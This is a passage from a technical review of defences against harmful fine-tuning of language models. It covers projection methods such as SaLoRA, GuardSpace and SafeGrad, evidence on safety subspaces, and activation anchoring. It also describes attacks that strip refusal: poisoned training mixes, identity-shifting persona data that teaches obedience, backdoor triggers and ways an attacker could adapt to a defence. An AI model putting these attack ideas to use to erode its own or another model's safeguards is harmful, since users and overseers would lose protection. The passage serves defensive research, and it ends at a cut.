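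Strength can't be the whole explanation, though. At a 5% harmful share, ordinary training did 6.5 points of damage in Wu and colleagues' test, and SaLoRA prevented nearly all of it. Ordinary training did about the same damage in Entesari and Fazlyab's test (7.5 points), but SaLoRA prevented none of it. The tests used different models, tasks and learning rates, and possibly different implementations of SaLoRA, so we can't tell from them which difference explains why SaLoRA worked in only one.

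**The side on which the projection acts.** A further explanation follows from the formula for the method. Under the same simplification as for GuardSpace, one training step changes the layer's output on a new prompt x′ by

−η Σ (Sδᵢ)(xᵢ·x′).

S removes part of each error signal δᵢ but leaves the inner product xᵢ·x′ intact, whereas GuardSpace's projector shrinks the inner product.

Openly harmful examples are therefore probably hard for SaLoRA to handle, although they are easy for GuardSpace. Their activations resemble those of harmful test prompts, so any of their error signal that S leaves carries over to those prompts at full strength. This is consistent with GuardSpace's low harmful scores with up to 20% harmful data, although its own developers measured those scores, and on different models.

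Li, Si and colleagues' own theory points to the same gap. They prove that benign training disturbs the weights that respond to harmful prompts, because benign activations overlap with the input directions those weights act on. This overlap is on the layer's input side, but S acts only on the output side.

Of the four explanations, the existing data most directly support harmful dose, and they make poor coverage unlikely as a general cause. They can't separate the effect of the subspace's rank from the effect of the side on which the projection acts. A fairly small experiment could do this with one model and one poisoned dataset, using both kinds of projector built from the same harmful prompts. It would vary the number of deleted directions and measure how much of each harmful example's gradient remains after projection.

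None of the attackers in these tests adapted to SaLoRA. They added harmful examples from public datasets and trained in the ordinary way. An adaptive attacker could use the same data, and so should reach at least 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen in Li, Liu and colleagues' setting. SaLoRA blocked so little of the attack there that an attacker would have hardly any reason to adapt.

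## SafeGrad: removing the part of a gradient that conflicts with safety

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses a new direction to remove at every training step, whereas GuardSpace and SaLoRA fix theirs before training begins. The provider keeps a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe replies, and compares the gradient from the customer's data with the gradient from this set. If the customer's gradient would make the model less safe on the trusted set, SafeGrad removes the part of the gradient that would do so.

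### One training step

At each step, the provider draws one batch from the customer's data and one from the trusted set. The first batch gives the task gradient g_user, and the second gives the alignment gradient g_align. Training moves against a gradient, so a small step against g_user raises the alignment loss whenever g_user · g_align is negative. Yi and colleagues call this a conflict, and resolve it by replacing g_user with

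g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align,

which is perpendicular to g_align. If there is no conflict, g′_user is simply g_user. The weights then move against

g_final = g′_user + ρ g_align,

where ρ is 1 by default.

Suppose the task gradient is (2, −1) and the alignment gradient is (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so the projection changes the task gradient to (2, 0). Adding the alignment gradient then gives (2, 1), and a small step against (2, 1) lowers the alignment loss. Adding the two gradients without projecting would give (2, 0), and a step against that leaves the alignment loss unchanged to first order.

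*NeuronGuard* (2026) uses the same test but picks at random which of the two gradients to correct, so that the correction doesn't always weaken the same objective. In the example, correcting the alignment gradient instead gives (0.4, 0.8). The two gradients then sum to (2.4, −0.2), a step that makes the model slightly less safe. SafeGrad always corrects the task gradient, which suits a provider who puts safety first.

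### The loss that ties the model to its original

The alignment loss could simply train the model to imitate the safe replies. Yi and colleagues prefer

L_align = E[ D_KL( P_θ₀(· | x) ‖ P_θ(· | x) ) ],

where x is a trusted prompt, θ₀ the original weights and θ the current ones. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they match. This loss uses the probability of every possible token, whereas imitation uses only the tokens in the written reply, so each prompt carries more information. With ten trusted examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with imitation, which needed at least 100 examples to do comparably well.

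With the KL loss, SafeGrad can't detect a conflict at the first training step. At that point θ equals θ₀, so the loss is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the whole task gradient passes. Once the weights have moved by Δθ, the alignment gradient is roughly FΔθ, where F (the Fisher information matrix) describes how strongly each change to the weights alters the model's probabilities on the trusted prompts. SafeGrad therefore reacts after damage has begun, blocking further damage and pulling the model back. This delay should matter little as long as each step is small.

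### Recomputed and fixed directions

Recomputing the direction answers an objection to the earlier methods. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the directions safety depends on rotate as the weights change, so a projection computed once protects only the directions that mattered when it was computed.

In return, SafeGrad lacks the guarantee that an exact null space provides, which holds however far training goes. It removes at most one direction per step, though even a small adapter typically has millions of trainable parameters. It guarantees only that a small enough step won't raise the loss on the current safety batch.

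Even that holds strictly only for plain gradient descent. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate and carries over part of earlier steps. After the rescaling, the projected task gradient may no longer be perpendicular to the alignment gradient. GuardSpace avoids this problem because its projector is part of the layer.

### Results with up to 25% harmful data

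In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on Gemma-3-4B-IT for ten passes over 1,000 examples, a mix of SST-2 film reviews and harmful question-and-answer pairs. The trusted set had 100 examples. Llama Guard 3 classified the model's replies to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, and the harmful score is the share of replies it flagged as unsafe.

None of the defences compared with SafeGrad uses projection. SafeInstr mixes the trusted examples into the customer's data, and Lisa alternates between the two datasets while penalising large changes to the weights. BESA trains the model to refuse when a prompt contains a secret trigger, which the provider later adds to users' prompts. PTST leaves the safety instructions out during training and restores them when the model is in use.

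| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| BESA | 5.0% | 11.1% | 17.0% | 20.2% | 22.5% | 93.6% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

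SafeGrad's score barely changes as the share of harmful data rises, while the other four defences get steadily worse. GuardSpace's score also barely changed up to a 20% share, though it was tested on different models and with a different classifier.

The next table averages over the same five harmful shares for other tasks and models.

| Model and task | Harmful score, LoRA | Harmful score, SafeGrad | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeGrad |
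|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AG News | 42.0% | 3.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 33.2% | 3.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 53.1% | 2.9% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 45.5% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

On GSM8K, SafeGrad even beat ordinary training at the customer's task. Perhaps staying close to the original model preserved some of its maths skill.

These attacks are fixed, and Yi and colleagues tested no adaptive attacker. They took the harmful training data and the trusted examples from the same enriched version of BeaverTails, and the test prompts from BeaverTails as well. The safety batch therefore resembled both the attack and the test about as closely as a provider could hope.

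In an independent test, SafeGrad kept a model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), which proposes a rival method, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AG News with 10% of the data taken from AdvBench. With SafeGrad, the share of unsafe replies was 1.3% on StrongREJECT, 2.0% on JailbreakBench and 9.0% on HarmBench, compared with 0.3%, 3.0% and 9.5% for the original model. Task accuracy rose from 75.9% to 87.2%. Without SafeGrad, adding 500 safe examples to the same training data left 84.5% of HarmBench replies unsafe.

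SafeGrad uses nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary LoRA. A 1,000-step run took 27.7 gigabyte-hours (memory multiplied by time) with SafeGrad and 7.3 with LoRA. Replacing the KL loss with imitation cut SafeGrad's figure to 14.4, because imitation needs no second copy of the model, but the harmful score rose from 4.4% to 11.7% when 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. A provider could probably save much of the difference by computing the original model's probabilities on the trusted set once and storing them, since they never change.

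### How much of the protection comes from the projection

The measured conflict that SafeGrad removes is small. Yi and colleagues found a cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients of 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Removing the conflicting component leaves 99.9% of the task gradient's length at −0.05 and 98.7% at −0.16. Noise in small batches may hide a larger conflict.

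Either the small part of the gradient that SafeGrad removes has an outsized effect on refusal, or the alignment gradient it adds provides much of the protection. An experiment by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *When Safety Routing Breaks* gives good reason to suspect the second. They removed refusal from two models by full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, then brought attack success back to 0% with ten safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. SafeGrad's alignment gradient makes a similar repair at every step.

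The comparison with SafeInstr seems to favour the projection, since SafeGrad with the imitation loss scored 11.7% at a 20% harmful share and SafeInstr scored 32.7%. But SafeGrad also gives the safety batch the same weight as the customer's batch, while SafeInstr's 100 trusted examples mixed into 1,000 make up only about 9% of the data. Yi and colleagues don't report the natural control, which would keep the KL loss at the same weight and leave out the projection. They varied ρ from 0.5 to 100, which lowered the harmful score only from 4.4% to 3.4%, but this doesn't rule out the weighting as the explanation, because the KL gradient grows by itself as the model drifts.

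### When the safety batch points the wrong way

SafeGrad uses an estimate of the true alignment gradient from one batch. Suppose the task gradient is again (2, −1) and the true alignment gradient is again (0, 1), but the batch gives an estimate of (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of the task gradient and the estimate is 2·0.6 − 1·0.8 = +0.4. Because this is positive, SafeGrad detects no conflict and leaves the task gradient unchanged, including its harmful component of −1.

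Adding the alignment gradient offsets most but not all of the damage. The final gradient is (2.6, −0.2), so the step slightly raises the true alignment loss, whereas a correct estimate would have lowered it. This happens even though the estimate wasn't especially bad, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the true alignment gradient. An error in the other direction would harm the customer's fine-tuning instead, because SafeGrad would detect a conflict that doesn't exist and remove a useful part of the customer's gradient.

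The two-dimensional example exaggerates the danger from random error. In millions of dimensions, an error spread evenly over all of them would be almost perpendicular to the task gradient and would seldom change the sign of the inner product. However, the measured conflicts are also much weaker than the one in the example, so a smaller error can hide them.

The experiments suggest that sampling error is manageable. The harmful score was 4.6% with 10 trusted examples, 3.5% with 20 and 3.9% with 200. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction. It also finds that safety gradients occupy a low-rank subspace rather than a single line, and its own method removes conflicts with that whole subspace. An accurate estimate of the dominant direction is little evidence that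 the other directions are estimated well.

### Harm that the batch does not measure

A larger batch reduces random error but can't correct for a kind of request that the trusted set lacks. Suppose the first coordinate of a gradient affects the customer's task, the second affects refusal on the trusted prompts, and the third affects refusal on some other kind of harmful request. If the alignment gradient is (0, 1, 0) and a training example has the gradient (1, 0, −1), their inner product is zero. SafeGrad therefore leaves the example's gradient unchanged, and the model becomes more willing to answer the other kind of request. GuardSpace similarly depends on prompt coverage.

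How often this would happen depends on how closely different kinds of harm are linked inside the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after training on insecure code. It found that the gradients of the code examples aligned with the gradients of the unrelated harmful outputs that emerged. This alignment separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of up to 0.865, meaning that a randomly chosen insecure example ranked above a randomly chosen secure one up to 86.5% of the time. A gradient test can therefore catch some examples that look unrelated to the harm they cause. But the study took its reference gradients from that same harm, which a provider may not have thought to include in its own reference data.

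SafeGrad also tests each customer batch as a whole. Examples that agree with the alignment gradient can offset others that conflict with it, so the batch may show no overall conflict even though some of it is harmful. Both limits follow from the algorithm, but no experiment has yet shown an attacker exploiting either against SafeGrad.

### Drift over many steps

Springer and colleagues describe another way around a first-order test. Write g for the gradient of the customer's loss and ∇g for its matrix of second derivatives. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

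−t g + (t²/2) ∇g g.

If g is perpendicular to the safety-sensitive directions, the first term does no harm, but the second may still point partly along them. If it does, displacement in those directions grows with t², and the damage to safety grows with the square of the displacement, or t⁴. The experiments support the claim that safety depends on a few directions, but don't test the predicted rate of growth.

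In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, choosing training examples with low initial conflict reduced the damage to safety but did not prevent most of it. They selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled a harmful reference gradient and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them with no defence. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. With a second selection method, it rose to 66.7%.

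SafeGrad has an advantage over a one-off selection because it repeats the test and adds a correction at every step. However, the steps it allows can still raise the alignment loss. Suppose that loss is ½(y² + z²) and the weights (y, z) have drifted from (0, 0) to (3, 4), where the loss is 12.5 and its gradient is (3, 4). SafeGrad would allow a step of (−0.4, 0.3) because it is perpendicular to the gradient, but the step raises the loss to 12.625. A hundred such steps, each perpendicular to the current gradient and a tenth as long as the current displacement, would multiply the loss by 2.7.

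Each perpendicular step raises the alignment loss in proportion to the square of the step size, while the added alignment gradient lowers it in proportion to the step size itself. With small steps, the added gradient should therefore limit drift on the trusted prompts. This is consistent with SafeGrad's harmful score, which stayed flat over 1,000 steps when 25% of the data was harmful. The same argument doesn't cover requests that the trusted set doesn't represent, where drift can accumulate without producing an alignment gradient to oppose it. This is also an inference from the algorithm, since neither Springer and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested SafeGrad.

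## Can harmful training be confined to a few directions?

A projection defence can work well only if the directions that matter for refusal are few enough to remove and customers don't need them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions that affect safety but not usefulness and found none. Lu, Sha and colleagues, in *Safety Anchor*, confined harmful training to randomly chosen directions, and the training still succeeded every time. Both results count against projection, though neither rules it out.

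### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe and colleagues used five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5. As in Safe LoRA, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's. They then ranked the output directions of the difference by singular value. They fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. From each update, they kept only the part in the top-ranked directions, which is roughly the part Safe LoRA treats as safe.

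The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. The control used the same number of directions from a random matrix. Accuracy is for the model trained on maths, and harmfulness (GPT-4o-mini's average grade from 1 to 5) is for the model trained on harmful data.

| Model | Accuracy before and after training | Accuracy, top quarter | Accuracy, random quarter | Harmfulness before and after training | Harmfulness, top quarter | Harmfulness, random quarter |
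|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13%, 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47%, 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61%, 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74%, 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20%, 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The top quarter of directions held about the same share of each update's energy as a random quarter, but it preserved more of the harm on all five models. It also preserved more of the maths gain on four, though on two of those the difference was one point. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, whether useful or harmful, so confining an update to them does not make it safe.

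This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that projecting the update onto the alignment directions repaired refusal better than simply shrinking it, but the two comparisons have different baselines. A harmful update of a given size may do the most damage in its original direction, less when confined to the alignment directions, and the least when confined to random ones.

Other defences remove the safety directions from the update instead of keeping them. To test this approach, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the top directions. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. Their table for this experiment describes the opposite operation, keeping the top directions, so it can't confirm the size of the drop, but it does show the same lack of selectivity. When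 they kept half of the directions, Llama-2-7B retained half of its maths gain and 31% of its rise in harmfulness, and the scores were identical for a random subspace of the same size.

The pattern also appeared when they defined the safety directions using base models fine-tuned only on safe answers, and in a Llama model they trained with DPO. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they projected ten layers one at a time, and none separated safety from usefulness.

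### What overlapping subspaces mean

Some other set of directions might still be specific to safety. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the main directions of two updates, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other.

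When updates from alignment, harmful training and maths training were compared, the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. A dedicated safety subspace should make them overlap most, because both change refusal. Part of the reason for this result may be that the harmful and maths updates came from short training runs that started at the same weights, whereas alignment started from the base model.

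Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one maths and two harmful. Activations from the two harmful datasets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths dataset. The team takes this as evidence that harmful prompts don't occupy a separate region of activation space.

But two groups of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (3, 1) and (4, 1), and two harmless ones have (1, 3) and (1, 4). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, yet a classifier can separate them by which coordinate is larger. The experiment is therefore compatible with the simple classifiers that Lee and colleagues trained to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

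The overlap of the spans is the relevant measure for a null-space defence, because deleting the directions that harmful prompts use also deletes directions that the customer's data use. GuardSpace's results suggest that the resulting loss of usefulness can be small, since it kept harmful scores low on poisoned data with about the same maths accuracy as ordinary LoRA. So, at least against a fixed attack, a defence can sometimes reduce harm without losing as much usefulness, despite the entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues found.

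### Looking for better coordinates

How concentrated safety appears depends on the coordinates. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, collected a layer's activations H on harmful prompts paired with safe replies and computed the eigenvectors U of HHᵀ. They rewrote the layer's weights W as WU. In these coordinates, they froze the weights to which the loss on safe replies was most sensitive and trained the rest on an ordinary task.

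They measured safety on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and averaged the results into a score where lower is safer. The score was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the original weights frozen, and 18.4 with half frozen. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates gave a score of 14.7. This is good evidence that activations give a better basis than individual weights. But the comparison used ordinary task training, which puts much less pressure on refusal than a deliberate attack would.

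Other researchers still defend the idea of a low-rank safety subspace. *LoX* (2025) defines it as the top directions of the alignment update and hypothesises that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting them. *LSSF* (2026) reports that adding low-rank safety components to a model made it safer with little loss of general ability, and infers that the components are independent of general ability. That inference is too strong, because a model may tolerate an addition along certain directions and still need those directions to learn a new task.

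Springer and colleagues offer more direct evidence that safety is sensitive to only a few directions. They estimated how strongly changes to the weights would alter the model's probabilities on 100 safe replies, and found that a few directions dominated. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' results, because directions that strongly affect safety can also strongly affect other abilities.

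### Harmful training in random subspaces

Lu and colleagues asked how much freedom harmful training needs. They gave each weight matrix a rank-one update,

ΔW = BAᵀ,

drew the vector A at random and froze it, then trained only B. On an input activation x, this update changes the layer's output by B(A·x). Training could choose the change in the output, but the input direction that triggered it stayed fixed. An ordinary rank-one adapter would also train A, and could therefore turn towards an easier direction.

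They ran eight trials with different random vectors, and harmful training succeeded in all of them, with harmful scores above 65% on 1,000 unseen prompts. In their main experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of film reviews and harmful examples gave a score of 67.8%. The eight updates were almost perpendicular to one another, with cosine similarities between −0.01 and 0.01.

Even a random rank-one update can leave thousands of entries in B to train. If the trials followed the paper's standard configuration, with an adapter on every linear layer of Llama-3.1-8B, training could adjust about 1.4 million numbers, which is under 0.02% of the model's weights but far more than a few directions.

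### The two propositions

Lu and colleagues support the trials with two short proofs. The orthogonality proposition states that updates built from independent random vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions. For two updates BᵢAᵢᵀ and BⱼAⱼᵀ, the inner product of the matrices is

tr(AᵢBᵢᵀBⱼAⱼᵀ) = (Bᵢ·Bⱼ)(Aᵢ·Aⱼ).

Dividing by the norms gives the cosine similarity of the updates, which is the cosine between Bᵢ and Bⱼ multiplied by the cosine between Aᵢ and Aⱼ. The cosine between the B vectors is at most 1 in size, regardless of training. The cosine between two random vectors with d entries is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. This approaches zero as d grows, so the product must too.

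The feasibility proposition is that a random A almost surely leaves some way to reduce the harmful loss. Let G be the gradient of that loss with respect to the full matrix W, and assume G is nonzero. The proof has four steps.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to B is GA.
2. This gradient vanishes only if A lies in the null space of G. Since G isn't zero, its null space has at most d − 1 dimensions.
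3. A vector drawn from a normal distribution in d dimensions has probability zero of landing exactly in a smaller subspace, so GA is almost surely not zero.
4. B starts at zero, so a small step to B = −ηGA changes the loss by approximately −η‖GA‖², which is negative.

### A non-zero gradient is not a successful attack

The feasibility proof covers only the first small step. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee training will continue until the model complies with harmful requests. The evidence that training can get that far comes from the eight trials.

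The available gradient may also be very weak. Projecting the gradient onto a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions leaves on average 1/4,096 of its squared length, so typically about 1/64 of its length. To first order, an update in that subspace must be about 64 times as long as one along the full gradient to lower the loss by the same amount.

Training in a random subspace can work poorly, as one study found on a task quite different from removing refusal. In *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) trained rank-one adapters to caption images. With the usual random starting direction, the captions scored 98 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. Starting the adapter along the average difference between the model's image and text activations raised the score to 141. They attribute the lower score to weak early gradients.

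### Whether the trials show that harmful directions are everywhere

The eight successes don't show that harmful directions are ubiquitous. Lu and colleagues infer that they are, arguing that a random search would almost certainly fail if harmful directions were rare. But a random direction almost always overlaps a harmful one a little, so an attack can work even if there is only one harmful direction. Suppose that only the third of three coordinates affects refusal, and an attacker may move only along the random direction (2, 2, 1). One step changes the third coordinate by 1, so the attack works, but it would fail if a defence deleted the third coordinate from every update.

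The trials show that harmful training can succeed in many random subspaces, but they didn't test whether it would still succeed after a defender had deleted the directions that these subspaces share with refusal. The freezing experiments are better evidence of alternative routes, because the damage moved to later layers when Lee and colleagues froze the earlier ones.

Perpendicular weight changes can have the same effect inside the model, so the near-orthogonality of the updates does not show that the model has eight separate ways to lose its refusals. For example, if one update has A = (1, 0) and another has A = (0, 1), both with the same B, the updates are perpendicular, but each changes the layer's output by B on the activation (1, 1).

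### Why the proof does not cover a null-space projector

If A is random, the factor A·x in the output change is nonzero for almost every activation x, including those of harmful prompts, so training can choose B to suppress refusal. With GuardSpace's projector and an exact null space, A·x is zero on every sampled harmful prompt, so no choice of B has an effect on those prompts.

Lu and colleagues argue that the feasibility result extends to defences that block k directions, as long as k is much smaller than d, because a random A will almost surely have a component in the remaining directions. They are right about A, but the proof also requires the harmful gradient G to have a component there. G is a sum of terms δxᵀ, so it has no such component if every training activation x lies within the blocked directions, however small k is.

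An attacker's data will rarely satisfy that condition exactly, so some gradient usually remains and the proposition applies. But the proposition guarantees only a lower loss on the attacker's own examples, not that the model will become less likely to refuse other harmful prompts.

The random trials are more relevant to SaLoRA, which deletes 32 directions from a layer's output and leaves A·x unchanged. Under SaLoRA, a random A would still respond to harmful prompts, and B could use thousands of other output directions. This fits SaLoRA's weak results on poisoned data. SafeGrad is harder to assess because at every step it adds a gradient that restores refusal, and the random trials didn't include anything similar.

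### Limiting distance instead of direction

A defender who can't identify the harmful directions could instead limit the total size of the update, but this didn't prevent harmful training in a test by Lu and colleagues. They trained a model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Harmless training on film reviews, without the penalty, moved the weights by more than 2.

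Distance is a poor measure of safety, since the model became far more harmful without moving further from its starting point. However, the experiment used a soft penalty at a single strength, not a hard limit. A tight enough limit must stop the attack, because at a distance of zero the model is unchanged. But it might also prevent the model from learning the customer's task.

This result also helps explain why plain shrinking worked in the Safe LoRA experiments. A penalty applied during training favors small updates that do as much harm as possible. Lee and colleagues instead shrank the update after ordinary training, which had not optimized for harm at a small size.

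Penalising the average distance between the original and current activations across all layers didn't work either. The harmful score rose from 12% at step 120 to 59% at step 480, while the distance stayed at about 35. Shifts that affect refusal and shifts that don't can produce the same average distance.

### Acting on activations

Targeting particular activation directions may work better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in a narrow domain becomes harmful on unrelated questions. It found a small subspace in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Deleting this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas deleting a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Deleting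 the same persona subspace from the weight gradient had no visible effect (26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7%).

A likely reason is that gradient projection stops updates to the trained matrices from writing directly into the subspace, but other changes to the matrices' outputs can still make later parts of the model write into it. Nadaf trained different sets of matrices in the two interventions, so the comparison between them is imperfect. Deleting the subspace from the activations also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. The study covered one model and general misalignment, so the result may not carry over to refusal.

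Lu and colleagues propose Safety Bottleneck Regularization, a defence that also acts on activations. It uses the final hidden state h, the vector from which the model computes the probability of its next token. Each possible token t has a fixed vector w_t, and its score is h·w_t, so a change inside the model can affect the reply only by changing h.

Before fine-tuning, the defender records h at the end of a few harmful prompts, called anchors. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus

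λ · average ‖h_current − h_original‖²

over the anchors, with λ = 50. In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues used eight anchors and trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes on four tasks, with 10% harmful data. The table shows averages over the tasks.

| Method | What it does | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 70.70% | 78.07% |
| Vaccine | Trains the model to withstand shifts in its activations | 62.53% | 73.34% |
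| Booster | Penalises harmful gradient directions | 62.33% | 73.66% |
| Lisa | Penalises distance from the safe weights | 52.45% | 73.50% |
| DeepAlign | Holds the probabilities of the first few tokens near the original | 25.10% | 76.04% |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | Holds h near the original on anchors | 5.68% | 78.17% |

None of the four rival defences uses projection. Booster is the closest, since it targets harmful gradient directions, but it uses a penalty instead of deleting them. The paper's broad claim that constraints on parameters and gradients fail is therefore not based on tests of Safe LoRA, SaLoRA, GuardSpace or SafeGrad.

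The harmful score depended heavily on which single layer Lu and colleagues anchored. It ranged from 76.8% at layer 2 to 55.9% at layer 30, and dropped to 5.8% only at layer 32, the last. Later layers could evidently undo what an earlier anchor had preserved. This weakness affects a constraint on one layer, whereas GuardSpace constrains every matrix it trains.

A single anchor reduced the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how the model groups prompts. The final states of other harmful prompts were close to the anchor's, with an average squared distance of about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts were film reviews, which also differ from harmful requests in format. The paper doesn't report whether the defence makes the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

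The protection held up under stronger versions of the same attack. With 30% harmful data, the harmful score was 7.3% on Llama, 6.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3% on Gemma-1.1-7B. On Llama, it stayed low over 50 training passes. Under a backdoor attack, the harmful score on prompts with the trigger was 4.7%, compared with 65.7% without a defence.

The attacker did not adapt to the anchoring in any of these tests. The penalty applies to the state at the end of the prompt, which determines only the first token of the reply, so an attacker could choose data that keep that token the same and change the later ones. An attacker could also look for harmful requests whose final states lie far from the anchors.

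## Identity-shifting and benign-looking training data

Most attacks on projection defences so far have used openly harmful examples, which resemble the prompts that defenders use to build their projections. Training can also weaken refusal when none of the examples is harmful. Researchers have shown convincingly that such data can weaken an undefended model and that it can pass a content filter. We can infer little from those results about whether it can defeat a projection defence, and there is much less evidence on that question.

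### Teaching a persona with ten examples

Qi and colleagues designed identity-shifting data for closed fine-tuning services, where the provider may reject openly harmful examples. They wrote ten short conversations by hand, each starting with a system prompt that gave the model a new identity whose first duty was to obey the user. In some conversations the model restated this identity, and in others it gave a fixed, agreeable opening and then carried out a harmless request.

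They then tested the model on 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the share of answers that received the most harmful grade.

| Model | Before | 3 passes | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

The test prompts used the same standing instruction and phrasing as the training examples. The instruction alone did not make the original models comply, and it often triggered refusals, so the training caused the compliance. But the fine-tuned models were tested with the persona in place, so the figures don't show how these models would answer without it.

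The attack probably works because refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Training on an agreeable opening changes the probabilities of those tokens, even if the request is harmless.

Results can vary widely between runs. *LoX* reports three runs of the identity-shifting attack in each setting. On an undefended Llama-2-7B, attack success was 78%, 85% and 90%, but on one version of Mistral-7B it was 0%, 42% and 68%. So a single run is weak evidence that a defence works.

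The LoX defence extrapolates the main directions of safety training instead of projecting the update. It lowered average attack success on Llama-2-7B from 84.3% to 42.3%, though individual runs ranged from 12% to 77%. In another Llama-2-7B setting, with a smaller dataset, average attack success was 81.3% with LoX and 69.3% without it. So a defence built on low-rank safety directions can fail against identity-shifting data, although LoX, unlike projection, doesn't restrict what training can change.

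Adding safety examples to the training data worked better, lowering average attack success to 14% in the first Llama-2-7B setting. Qi and colleagues also found that, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding ten safety examples to the ten persona examples reduced the harmful share from 87.3% to 13.0%.

### Damage from ordinary data

Qi and colleagues also trained both models for one pass on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar public dataset. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers given the highest harmfulness grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. Training on thousands of these ordinary examples raised the share much less than training on ten persona examples did.

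The damage was also consistently worse for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. A provider who tested only a few kinds of request could miss much of the harm.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against refusal. Later work supports a narrower version of the first explanation. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless training suppressed refusal in models that take spoken input but left their ability to detect harmful requests intact. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that such training disrupts the output-side mechanism that makes a model refuse a request it has recognised as harmful. If so, the model still has most of what it needs to refuse, which would explain why a few safety examples can repair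 it.

### How much depends on the training settings

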